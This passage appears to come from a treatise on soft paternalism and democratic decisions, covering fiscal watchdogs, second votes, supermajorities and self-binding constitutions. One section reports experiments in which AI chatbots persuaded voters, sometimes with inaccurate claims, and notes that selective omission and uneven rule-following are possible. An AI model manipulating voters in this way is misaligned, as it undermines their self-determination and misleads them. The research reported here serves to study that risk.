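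In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) drew criticism from right and left. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, questioned whether it was needed, though his economic spokesman soon ruled out abolishing it. On the left, the Trades Union Congress called it a "straitjacket" on growth. Eaton replied in *Don't abolish the OBR* (2026) that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had cut welfare to meet rules she had chosen, and could have changed the rules or raised taxes instead. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* likewise says that the government is free to disagree with the OBR and set policy accordingly.

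Both are right about the law, but Reeves had less freedom in practice. If she had loosened her rules after a bad forecast, lenders might have charged the government more to borrow. The OBR does not control lenders, so its forecast was a warning rather than a threat, but it could still make some choices more expensive.

Ministers need the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss any of the three people who run the OBR. This protects the OBR against a compliant chairman, but the post can still go unfilled. Hughes resigned as chairman in December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to an OBR report. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, and the MPs approved Jonathan Haskel in July 2026. Van Geest thinks a government that wanted to weaken the OBR would do better to cut its budget than to sack its chairman, because a dismissal is very visible, while the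 work and reputation of an understaffed office decline slowly. A review she led proposed requiring ministers to tell the committee before making major cuts.

Rules about appointments also work only if politicians follow them. In November 2026, senators questioned Trump's nominee to lead the Government Accountability Office, which audits public spending for Congress. By law, a commission recommends candidates to the president after an extensive review, but WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that no such review took place. The president could not do this at the CBO, because he does not nominate its director, but a majority in Congress could appoint a compliant one.

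### When an estimate becomes a decision

A forecaster can end up deciding things without recommending anything. In 1985, Congress set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the CBO and the president's budget office forecast a deficit above the limit, the head of the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) would calculate the necessary spending cuts, and the president had to order them. No vote on the cuts was needed, so a forecaster who raised his estimate by a few billion dollars could have closed a programme. The Supreme Court struck down this procedure in 1986 because Congress had given the power to carry out a law to an official it could remove, the head of the accounting office.

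The Dutch separate reporting budget figures from judging them. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee that if the government plans to spend 202 against a ceiling of 200, the CPB only reports the 202. A separate body, the Council of State, says whether the excess is acceptable. In Washington, too, the CBO supplies the figures and the budget committees of Congress enforce the rules. Elmendorf said that when congressional leaders asked him whether they could do something, he would answer that of course they could, and that it was up to them.

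It also helps if a scorekeeper cannot choose what it assesses. The CBO has to assess nearly every bill that a committee approves, and it works for the minority as well as the majority. If it could choose, it could damage bills it disliked by publishing accurate estimates of their costs and not estimating the costs of others.

The same separation is possible in a referendum. Suppose a law cancelled any proposal that the scorekeeper expected to cost voters more than 3% of their income. Ann would lose her vote on a proposal even if she would willingly pay 5% of her income for it, and a slightly more pessimistic forecaster could cancel proposals that another would have let through. If the law instead required the state to print the forecast on the ballot, with its range and the main effects it leaves out, Clare would learn about the expected loss and Ann could still vote to accept it.

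## An AI that warns and leaves the decision to the people

A line on a ballot can't answer questions, but a chatbot can. Suppose the province voting on its property tax sets up an AI system that tells anyone who asks that abolishing the tax will close the coastal hospital, explains where the figures come from and responds to doubts. It has no power over the vote or the budget. Someone might argue that such an AI leaves the people's right to decide intact:

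1. Nobody violates a people's self-determination without overriding its decision.
2. An AI that warns voters and then stands back overrides nothing.
3. An AI that does this therefore fully respects the people's self-determination.

The province has made the second premise true by giving the AI no power to stop anything. The first premise is weaker, because McMahan counts manipulation from outside as intervention, along with coercion and compulsion, and someone who can manipulate voters doesn't need to override them. The argument works only if an AI can warn voters without controlling how they vote.

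### Persuasion strong enough to settle the vote

If a chatbot can persuade most people, leaving the decision to them makes little difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after talking to the model for about nine minutes. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first.

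Models persuaded best when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. But the models that made the most factual claims tended to be less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

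Referendums may be easier to influence than elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinion moved by more than ten points. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

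*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

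Five to ten months later, among the people the researchers could survey again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment by other researchers with 5,267 people, in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

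But persuasion only has to last until polling day. In the province, where 54% voted to abolish the tax, the result would change if just over 4% of all voters switched sides. If a quarter of voters used the chatbot, it would have to persuade about 16% of them to switch. The Swiss marriage-tax vote was much closer. The experiments measured opinions, and Felix Simon of the University of Oxford points out in heise's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* that people who change their preference don't necessarily change their vote. Even so, a popular chatbot could plausibly settle a close referendum.

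A defender of the argument can reply that an effective warning is still only a warning. An officer who changes a traveller's mind completely by telling him that the bridge is rotten has taken nothing from him, as long as the traveller turns round because of the bridge. In the 2026 experiments, however, people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. Someone who changes their mind after hearing 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may have understood a good reason, or may just have been impressed by the number of claims.

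The reply therefore works only for an AI that is trying to inform people, and the models in these experiments had instructions to persuade. Their persuasiveness does not seem to have come from dishonesty. When the 2025 researchers told one model to make up facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

### Chatbots that only inform

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot much closer to the one in the province. Before California's November 2024 election, they gave 1,463 voters either the state's official guide to a ballot measure or a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide. Chatbot users did 18% better on detailed questions, spent 10% less time on them, and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot had no clear effect on how people voted, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

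A week later, the two groups did equally well on a quiz without either source. The chatbot had helped people give better answers while they were using it, but the advantage didn't last. This matters less to someone who fills in a postal ballot at home than to someone who must remember the answers in a polling booth.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in Britain in which 2,858 people researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and improved by almost the same amount. The AI Security Institute, the British government body whose researchers took part, reports that this held even when the chatbot was told to be more persuasive.

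These gains may not reach everyone equally. An experiment with 922 people in the United States and India found that searching through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women, according to *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*. Dahl wanted citizens to have an equal opportunity to learn, and a chatbot that mostly helped one group would be a poor way to provide it.

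The British result is reassuring about accuracy, but it also shows that people can learn true things from a source that is pushing them towards one side. Whether they end up leaning that way may depend on which facts the source selects.

### Choosing which harms to mention

Suppose voters are deciding whether to abolish a property tax, and abolishing it will close the hospital. It may also let pensioners stay in their homes, bring in new residents and force cuts at the library. An AI that mentioned only the hospital closure would be accurate, but its warning would still favour keeping the tax. Anyone can read a government leaflet and point out what it omits, but a chatbot has thousands of private conversations, and its omissions may differ from one to the next. It could tell coastal voters about the hospital and inland voters about their tax bills, and no one would see that the two groups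 had been told different things.

An AI can be slanted even if nobody intends it to be. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to the facts, yet in the United States, Canada and Poland, those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge may itself be uneven.

The AI has to select which effects to mention, because no voter could read about all of them. Every adviser selects, including the officer who mentions the rotten planks but not the view, and selecting arguably becomes control only when the adviser alone decides what to leave out. The province could let both campaigns nominate effects for the chatbot to cover and require it to raise all of them with anyone who asks about the proposal in general. It could also publish the chatbot's instructions and let journalists test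 its answers. The campaigns and the press would then have had a fair chance to find any bias that remained.

### What developers' rules say about politics

The companies that build the models have their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour, says that models should not steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. It forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or groups, but allows persuasive political writing for a general audience. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions. It warns that because a model talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

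Both companies thus want roughly what the province wants, but models do not always comply. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers with prompts based on published rules and used other models to judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules in nearly 80% of cases. It did worse on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions.

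Developers have since replaced these models, and the scores were imprecise even at the time. With 20 prompts per rule, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points. The researchers also picked prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so the scores don't show how often a model breaks a rule in ordinary use. Even so, a province shouldn't treat a company's rule as proof of how its chatbot will behave, particularly since the company can change the rule without asking the voters.

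### A whole electorate that relies on one source

Even an accurate and balanced adviser could make an electorate's decisions worse. If a million voters face a question with one right answer, and each has a 52% chance of finding it and makes mistakes independently, Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority is practically certain to be right. If 5% of them instead follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, while everyone else votes as before, each follower is much more likely to be right. But whenever the AI is wrong, all 50,000 followers are wrong together. The right answer then gets 52% of the other 95%, or 49.4% of all votes, and loses. The majority is now right only 90% of the time, and whoever controls the AI can decide the result.

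The example overstates how well voters do without an AI, because real voters don't make their mistakes independently. The electorate that took its opinions from eleven newspapers was right only about 53% of the time, and would do far better by following the AI. Relying on one source can therefore improve a people's decisions while giving someone else control over those decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about the companies that supply persuasive models. These companies could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models.

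This is still some way off. In a survey that accompanied the British trials by Luettgau and colleagues, up to 32% of chatbot users said they had asked one for information relevant to the 2024 election, and most of them presumably had other sources too.

People also rely on a single weather service without feeling that it governs them. Their ability to notice a bad source and switch to another protects them. There is some evidence that voters react to signs of bias. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of economists' consensus view on a topic they were wrong about, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. But people were responding to perceived bias, so a campaign could make an honest chatbot less persuasive just by calling it partisan.

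The province would do better to offer several models from different developers and show voters where they disagree. If the models were trained on much the same text, they could make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. The province should therefore keep at least one source that does not depend on AI, such as a citizens' panel or a budget office whose staff check the figures themselves.

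### An adviser too reliable to refuse

Suppose instead that the AI earns its influence by almost always being right. The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model tested. Based on the trend at the time, it expected models to catch up around the end of 2026.

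Ben voted for a proposal because he put the chance of a loss at 50%, while economists put it at 80%. Suppose an AI's estimate is also 80%, and events to which it gave that probability have happened 80% of the time. Ben is free to reject the estimate, but he has no good reason to unless he knows something the AI does not. If he accepts it, he would vote no. If everyone is in his position, the vote looks like a formality.

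Ben still has two possible answers. The first is that forecasters earn their records on questions that events will settle, such as whether inflation will be above 3% in June. Nobody can score an estimate of what a referendum cost in that way, whether it comes from an AI or an economist. The AI may be good at such estimates, but Ben has less reason to assume so.

His second answer holds even if the forecast is perfect. The AI may know how much income he will lose, but its record is no evidence of how much the proposal is worth to him. So Ann could believe the economists completely and still vote yes. Voters who accepted every forecast would still have to decide what to do about them.

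The objection identifies a real danger, which is that officials might treat any vote against the AI's forecast as evidence that voters were incompetent, and annul the result on that ground. The warning would then in effect be a veto. Feinberg did not allow his tribunal to infer incompetence in this way.

### Proposals to keep AI at arm's length

Several recent proposals would give AI a role in public discussion but not in the decision. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue in *Position* (2026) that AI should "inform and enable choices, not make them", and that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions. They would use AI to summarise thousands of comments, translate between languages and encourage people to reflect on their opinions. They want AI to make information easier to access without rushing people's thinking, because people need time to understand others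 and change their minds. Reber's *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025) lists thirteen possible uses of AI, including summarising candidates' platforms and tracking whether a government keeps its promises.

Researchers have already built tools of this kind. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave people arguing about politics online an assistant that suggested how to word their messages. They could accept, edit or ignore its suggestions. Their partners enjoyed the conversations more, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but policy positions did not change.

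In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to help people accept decisions they had opposed. An AI interviewed people about their experiences of work, and some of the 181 participants could then explore what others had said. Everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had explored the interviews considered the decisions more legitimate. Such a tool could reconcile outvoted people to unfair results as well as fair ones, because it made people more accepting without making the decisions any better.

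An arm's-length rule keeps AI out of the vote count, but the objections above concern what happens before the count. A chatbot that persuaded a tenth of the electorate would still comply with the rule.

### Abandoning an ignorant people

The opposite complaint is that warning voters and then standing back is not enough. If the AI knows that the hospital will close and that many patients will die on the longer journey inland, and most voters do not know this, deferring to them looks like negligence. Likewise, the officer at the bridge would deserve blame if he warned the traveller in a language the traveller did not understand and then watched him fall.

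One answer is that an AI able to block proposals would make mistakes as well. Suppose 10 in every 100 proposals would do grave harm, and the AI classifies 90% of harmful and 90% of harmless proposals correctly. It would flag nine harmful proposals and nine harmless ones. If it had a veto, half of the proposals it blocked would be harmless. If it could only warn, voters might still be frightened into rejecting some of the nine harmless proposals, but they could also look at the AI's reasons and approve the proposals.

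This answer gets weaker as AI improves. At 99% accuracy, about 92% of the proposals the AI blocked would be harmful. A people might reasonably want that protection and, as with the simulated vote, could adopt such a veto if they kept the power to repeal it. But somebody would have to tell the AI how much loss counts as grave harm and what gains could justify it. Ann and Clare disagree about that, so an AI that applied one answer to both would be deciding the question they were voting on.

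The complaint is right that an AI that stands back while voters are still ignorant isn't deferring to an informed choice, because they have not yet made one. Clare never heard about the loss of income, so she did not accept it. Feinberg's rule would allow somebody to step in briefly on her behalf, so a soft paternalist who relied only on the AI's warning would give up a protection that his own doctrine permits. But the AI need not be the one to step in. It can tell election officials and the public that the warning has not got through, and let institutions that answer to the voters decide what to do.

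### When warning and deferring would be enough

The argument that began with overriding a people's choice needs a more demanding first premise, because others can violate a people's self-determination by controlling how they judge as well as by blocking what they decide. An AI that warns voters and leaves the decision to them would respect their self-determination if they could examine its influence, correct that influence and do without it.

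The province should therefore instruct the chatbot to explain the proposal's effects and never to recommend a vote. Officials should judge it by what voters learn. They could test it beforehand by giving one randomly chosen group the chatbot and another a plain leaflet with the same facts. If the groups then knew the same amount but wanted to vote differently, at least one of the sources would be doing more than informing people. With about 1,600 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in support for the proposal.

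People outside the company that built the chatbot should decide which effects it has to cover, and both campaigns should have a say. The chatbot should answer slowly and briefly enough for people to follow, since the AI's advantage in the 2026 experiments came from the speed and length of its replies. Voters should have other sources that don't share its errors, and no official should be able to set aside the result of the vote because voters rejected the chatbot's forecast.

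Finally, voters must have taken in the warning, which officials can check with a survey. If most voters don't know that the hospital will close, the AI has not yet warned them, no matter how many conversations it has had. If most know and still want to abolish the tax, the AI should leave the decision to them.

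## Waiting periods, second votes and supermajorities

If a survey shows that voters haven't taken in a warning, officials need a way to delay the decision without making it for them. Feinberg's policeman may hold John Doe only until a tribunal finds out whether he really means to chop off his own hand. By the same standard, a rule that slows down a people's decision is a temporary check rather than an obstacle if it gives them time to learn or reconsider and then lets an informed, settled majority go ahead.

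### Delay in the House of Lords

Until 1911, the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, could veto bills. The Parliament Act of that year limited it to delaying most bills by up to two years, and a second Act cut the maximum delay to one year in 1949. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the rationale is that the Lords may ask the elected House of Commons to reconsider a bill, but the Commons should make the final decision.

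To override the Lords, the Commons must pass the same bill in two successive sessions of Parliament, which in practice means a delay of at least 13 months. The Lords can delay taxing and spending bills by only a month. They keep a full veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so a majority in the Commons can't use the procedure to put off an election. Only seven ordinary bills have become law this way, partly because the Lords see little point in defeating a bill that the government will reintroduce.

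In principle, this is close to Feinberg's temporary check, since the delay has a purpose and a time limit, but the Lords decide how to use the time. In June 2025, MPs voted by 314 to 291 to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek help to end their lives. Members of the Lords then proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026. According to Anews' *British plan to legalise assisted dying falters in parliamentary tug-of-war* (2026), those members said they were acting on advice from professional bodies. In Kenyon's *MPs plot to stop Lords from killing assisted dying bill* (2026), the MP Simon Opher accused them of undermining "the will of the elected chamber". Over 100 members of the Lords later agreed that their chamber had failed in its duty. LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying* reports that seven members had proposed or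 sponsored more than 800 of the amendments.

In September 2026, MPs rejected an almost identical bill by 286 to 270, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports. Compared with June 2025, 44 fewer MPs voted for the bill and five fewer voted against it, so it failed because it lost supporters. The delay therefore showed that support in the Commons wasn't settled, but this doesn't vindicate the opponents' tactics, because an ordinary pause of the same length would have shown it too.

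The procedure also makes it hard for MPs to act on second thoughts. England and Fox (2026) explain in *The assisted dying bill* that the second bill must be identical to the first, with narrow exceptions. MPs may attach suggested amendments, but the Lords have never accepted one. MPs therefore vote twice on the same proposal, but an MP who has come to like the idea and dislike a clause can do little except accept or reject the whole bill. Ordinary MPs find it even harder to use the procedure for their own bills, such as the assisted dying bill, because they don't control the parliamentary timetable. None has ever succeeded, so a power to delay such bills can work as a veto.

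Delay also has drawbacks. If the bill had eventually passed, some people would have died in the meantime without the choice it offered. And the second vote measured the views of MPs, not of the public, about 80% of whom support assisted dying in polls.

### Voting twice in Sweden and Nevada

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can amend the constitution only by adopting the same text twice, with a general election between the two votes. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* says this allows time to reflect and to think through the consequences. Voters who object to an amendment can elect a parliament that will drop it. British voters may not get that chance, because the Commons can pass a bill twice without an election in between.

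However, people choose a party for many reasons, so an election may be weak evidence of what they think of an amendment. Amendments can also come in packages, and voting twice on a package doesn't show whether people want each part of it. On 11 November 2026, the new Riksdag gave its second approval to a package that created a constitutional right to abortion and also allowed the state to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship. It passed by 292 votes to 51, according to Entrevue's *Sweden* (2026). The Left and Green parties broadly supported the abortion right but voted no because they opposed the rest, according to Edlund's *Rödgrön splittring om återkallande av medborgarskap*.

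The time for reflection was also short. The Riksdag first approved the package on 20 May, less than four months before the election on 13 September. According to the Riksdag's account of the changes, another amendment it adopted in November normally requires the first vote to take place at least four months before election day. This package would have missed that deadline by a week.

Johansson (2026) reports in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* that every amendment put to a second vote on 11 November passed. The second vote could still be useful, because parties may avoid proposing amendments they don't expect to survive an election.

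In Nevada, a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens must win at two consecutive general elections. In 2022, Nevadans approved Question 3, which would have opened primary elections to all voters and let people rank candidates in order of preference, by 53% to 47%. In 2024, they rejected it after an advertising war in which each side accused the other of deception. Sebelius concludes in *Who is the typical Nevada voter?* that Nevadans can change their minds after considering new arguments.

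That may be true, but many people vote in presidential elections and not in midterms, so the two electorates were different. Other voters may have responded to the advertisements without learning much from them. A pollster would have had to test people's knowledge of the proposal both times to find out whether the second vote was better informed.

In November 2026, two amendments approved in 2024 passed their second vote. A right to abortion won about 64% the first time and 63% the second. Support for a voter identification requirement fell from 73% to 62%, according to the unofficial results in *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results* (Byrne, 2026). The requirement still passed after losing 11 points, but the same fall would have defeated a proposal that started with 60%.

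### What a second vote filters out

Suppose a proposal is good if fully informed voters would approve it and bad if they would reject it. Suppose also that actual voters pass 70% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. A proposal's chance of becoming law then depends on how many separate votes it must pass and what happens between those votes.

| Rule | Bad proposals that become law | Good proposals that become law |
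|---|---|---|
| One vote | 30% | 70% |
| Two wins needed, with independent votes | 9% | 49% |
| Two wins needed, but the second result usually repeats the first | 26% | 66% |
| Two wins needed, with voters better informed the second time | 3% | 63% |
| One win needed, with a second vote only after a defeat | 51% | 91% |

If the votes are independent, requiring two wins cuts a bad proposal's chance of passing from 30% to 9% and a good one's from 70% to 49%. Both fall by 21 percentage points, so if good and bad proposals are equally common, the second vote stops as many good ones as bad ones. It is worth having only if bad proposals are more common, or if a bad law does more harm than a good one does good.

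Real votes are rarely independent, because mostly the same people vote both times, with much the same beliefs. A voter who thought in 2022 that abolishing a tax would cost nothing will vote for it again in 2024 if nobody has told him otherwise. Suppose the second result repeats the first in four cases out of five and is independent in the fifth. The chance that a bad proposal wins twice is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 9%, or about 26%.

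Voters who know what they want will give the same answer twice, so close agreement between two votes isn't always a bad sign. The rule works best if people learn something between the votes. If better-informed voters pass only 10% of bad proposals and 90% of good ones at the second vote, 3% of bad proposals and 63% of good ones become law. A waiting period with a public forecast and a citizens' panel may therefore achieve more than a second vote after two years in which nobody discusses the subject.

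### Asking again after a refusal

The last row of the table covers Ireland, where 53.4% of voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty on 12 June 2008. The treaty changed how the European Union makes decisions. In a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 22% of No voters said they had not known enough about the treaty. In Millward Brown's research for the Irish government, 42% gave a lack of knowledge, information or understanding as a reason.

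EU leaders then agreed that every country would keep a member of the European Commission, and gave Ireland guarantees on taxation, abortion and military neutrality. They did not change the treaty's text. On 2 October 2009, Irish voters approved it with 67.1% of the vote. No votes fell from about 862,000 to 595,000 even though turnout rose, so many of the original opponents must have switched sides or stayed at home.

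The surveys are a weaker argument for the second vote than they seem. A person who votes no because he doesn't understand a treaty resembles a traveller who stays off a bridge because he can't tell whether it is safe. He doesn't need rescuing, unlike Mill's traveller, who walks onto the bridge without knowing of any danger. But he hasn't rejected the treaty on its merits, so it is reasonable to explain it and ask him again. The government had less reason to ask people who understood the treaty and disliked it to vote again, though the guarantees may have answered some of their objections.

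Critics complain that governments repeat only the votes they lose. Irish voters had also rejected the EU's Nice Treaty in 2001 and accepted it in 2002, and Ireland held no third vote to confirm the second result. If votes are independent, a second vote after each defeat raises a bad proposal's chance of success from 30% to 51%, and a good one's from 70% to 91%. Both chances rise by 21 points, so repeating only defeats favours change as much as Nevada's rule obstructs it. A court that annuls a result because of official misinformation must first identify the error, whereas Irish ministers needed only parliament's agreement to hold another vote.

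A fairer rule would repeat every important vote, whichever side won, and hold a third if the first two disagreed. If the votes were independent, 21.6% of bad proposals and 78.4% of good ones would become law, both better than with a single vote. The extra votes would be expensive, and voters might tire of them. Repetition would also help less if people made the same mistakes each time.

But repeating a vote doesn't guarantee the result its organisers want. Missouri's voters put a right to abortion in their constitution in 2024. Two years later, they rejected a Republican-led amendment that would have replaced it with a ban with few exceptions, as BTPM's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) reports. A second vote can also reflect changed circumstances as well as better knowledge. The Irish result may be partly due to the banking crisis of September 2008, which gave people a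 new reason to value EU membership.

### Supermajorities

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority to make a change, often three-fifths or two-thirds of the votes. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to such rules in *Counting the Many* (2014) because they favour the status quo and give people's votes unequal weight. If a proposal needs two-thirds, one No vote cancels two Yes votes, so a minority can keep an arrangement that most people want to end.

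One reply is that everyone votes under the same rule and may end up on either side of it. That would be more convincing if people didn't know in advance who gains from existing arrangements. In November 2026, Iowa's voters decided that income tax increases must get a two-thirds vote in the legislature. People who want low taxes know that the rule will usually help them. If the imagined province adopted such a rule, half the voters could abolish its property tax, but it would take two-thirds to bring the tax back and reopen the hospital.

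A soft paternalist should also object that a supermajority rule doesn't measure what voters know. If 60% of the province wanted to abolish the tax and all of them knew about the hospital, they would lose every vote under a two-thirds rule. But if 70% wanted to abolish it and none of them had heard about the hospital, they would win the first vote. The rule also doesn't help when the harmful choice is to do nothing. The town that wrongly rejected its flood barrier would find it even harder to approve one.

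The best defence of supermajorities is that a wide margin protects a result against voters' mistakes. Simulations of the 2016 British referendum suggest that ignorance raised support for leaving the European Union by 2.5 to 10.6 percentage points. A threshold of 61% would have offset even the largest estimated effect. But ignorance can also reduce support for a proposal, and then the same threshold would make the error worse.

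Supermajority rules also produce awkward results near the threshold. When Montenegro voted on leaving its union with Serbia in 2006, the EU insisted on 55%, and 55.5% voted to leave. If the figure had been 54.5%, the country would have stayed in a union that most of its voters had rejected. Schwartzberg prefers what she calls complex majoritarianism, in which procedures make a majority deliberate for longer but don't give a minority a veto. This is close to what soft paternalism requires.

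### Matching the check to the harm

On Feinberg's sliding scale, more serious and less reversible choices need stronger evidence that they are voluntary. An ordinary tax cut is fairly easy to reverse, so a few months' delay with a published forecast should be enough. Officials could still keep the hospital's building and staff for a year in case voters changed their minds.

A constitutional amendment is harder to undo than an ordinary law, so it makes more sense to require a second vote on it after people have had time to learn about it. A second vote is easiest to justify for secession, because a seceding people may never get the chance to reverse its decision. But those who want independence should know before the first vote that there will be a second, and that the same majority will be enough. Otherwise, the losing side could add a new test after each defeat.

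A supermajority requirement is hard to justify as a temporary check, even for secession, because an informed people might never meet it. Its supporters have to argue either that the harm is grave enough to justify blocking some informed majorities, which is closer to hard paternalism, or that the requirement protects the minority, which isn't paternalism. A people facing a flood or a bank run may need no waiting period, because the delay could do more harm than a hasty decision.

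### Whether a people can bind itself

A waiting period seems less paternalistic if the voters imposed it on themselves. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster made Odysseus at the mast a standard model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and suggested that constitutions can work similarly. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he doubted the comparison, because Odysseus bound only himself, while constitution-makers often want to bind their opponents or successors. Elster cited the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people try only to bind others.

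Sweden's latest reform shows how difficult it is to separate the two. On 4 November 2026, the Riksdag gave final approval to a rule requiring two-thirds of its members to support future constitutional amendments at the second vote. The result was 284 to 61, according to Teige (2026) in *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards*. Two-thirds of the Riksdag's 349 members is 233, so the reform itself met the new threshold. According to a Social Democratic text that the Riksdag published, amendments already had that much support in practice.

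But while the rule may be self-restraint for the majority, it will also bind people who did not choose it. These include Swedes who are now too young to vote and the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that opposed the rule. In October 2025, the party asked for a referendum on it. The Riksdag reports that the request needed the votes of 117 members, a third of the total, and got 70.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacks the comparison with Odysseus more directly. If a man at a party gives a friend his car keys and tells her not to return them while he is drunk, she respects his wishes by refusing when he asks. Waldron contrasts this with Bridget, a woman torn between two religious outlooks. On a day when one of them seems right, she locks away her theology books and gives a friend the key. Later, her doubts return and she asks for it back. If the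 friend refuses, she is taking sides in Bridget's argument with herself rather than protecting her from drink or weakness of will.

Waldron thinks that peoples are usually in Bridget's position. Citizens disagree about rights and justice because these questions are hard. A later majority that wants to change the constitution may have thought about it as carefully as the earlier one did, so we can't assume that the first decision was more clear-headed than the second.

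This argument is much stronger against supermajority rules than against fixed delays or second majority votes. A friend who promises to return Bridget's key after a week, whatever she then believes, favours neither her old view nor her new one. The same is true of a fixed delay or a second majority vote, as long as it applies equally to changes in either direction. A friend who returns the key only if Bridget is twice as sure of her new view as of her old one favours the old one, as a two-thirds rule does.

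Waldron also points out that Odysseus relied on ropes, whereas a people that entrusts its rights to judges relies on other people's judgment. Rules that require counting votes or waiting for a date leave less room for judgment, though somebody may still have to interpret them. In Britain, the Speaker of the Commons has to certify that the Lords have rejected a bill twice, and the Institute for Government says it is far from clear what counts as a second rejection unless the Lords vote the bill down.

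A rule is easier to defend as the people's own if a later majority can repeal it. A majority can repeal a waiting period if voters can abolish it by waiting once more. Sweden's two-thirds rule will be harder to remove, because from 1 April 2027 it will apply to its own repeal as part of the constitution. If 60% of the Riksdag then voted to repeal it both before and after an election, the rule would remain in force.

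## Whether an informed mistake deserves more protection than an ignorant one

Suppose two countries, Norland and Westria, vote on the same plan to lower the pension age from 66 to 58 without raising contributions. In each country, pension actuaries forecast that the fund will run out in 14 years and that pensions will then fall by half. Every household in Norland received the forecast, both campaigns argued about it, and nine in ten voters could state it on polling day. In Westria, the pension office never released the forecast, and no voter knew it existed. Both countries adopt the plan by 56% to 44%, and the forecast proves correct in both.

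Feinberg's rule forbids anyone from stopping Norland, because its voters knew what they were choosing, but it allows someone to hold Westria back, at least until its voters have seen the forecast. Many democratic theorists would give both votes the same standing, since they don't think a people's right to decide depends on how well it decides.

### What the Norlanders' knowledge adds

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice*, asks why people want outcomes to depend on their own choices. Sometimes the reason is instrumental. A diner who orders for himself usually gets a meal he likes, though not if he is drunk or knows nothing about the cuisine. The Norlanders' vote is useful evidence of what they prefer because they weighed eight more years of retirement against a halved pension later. The Westrians thought the eight years were free, so their vote shows little about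 whether they would accept the loss.

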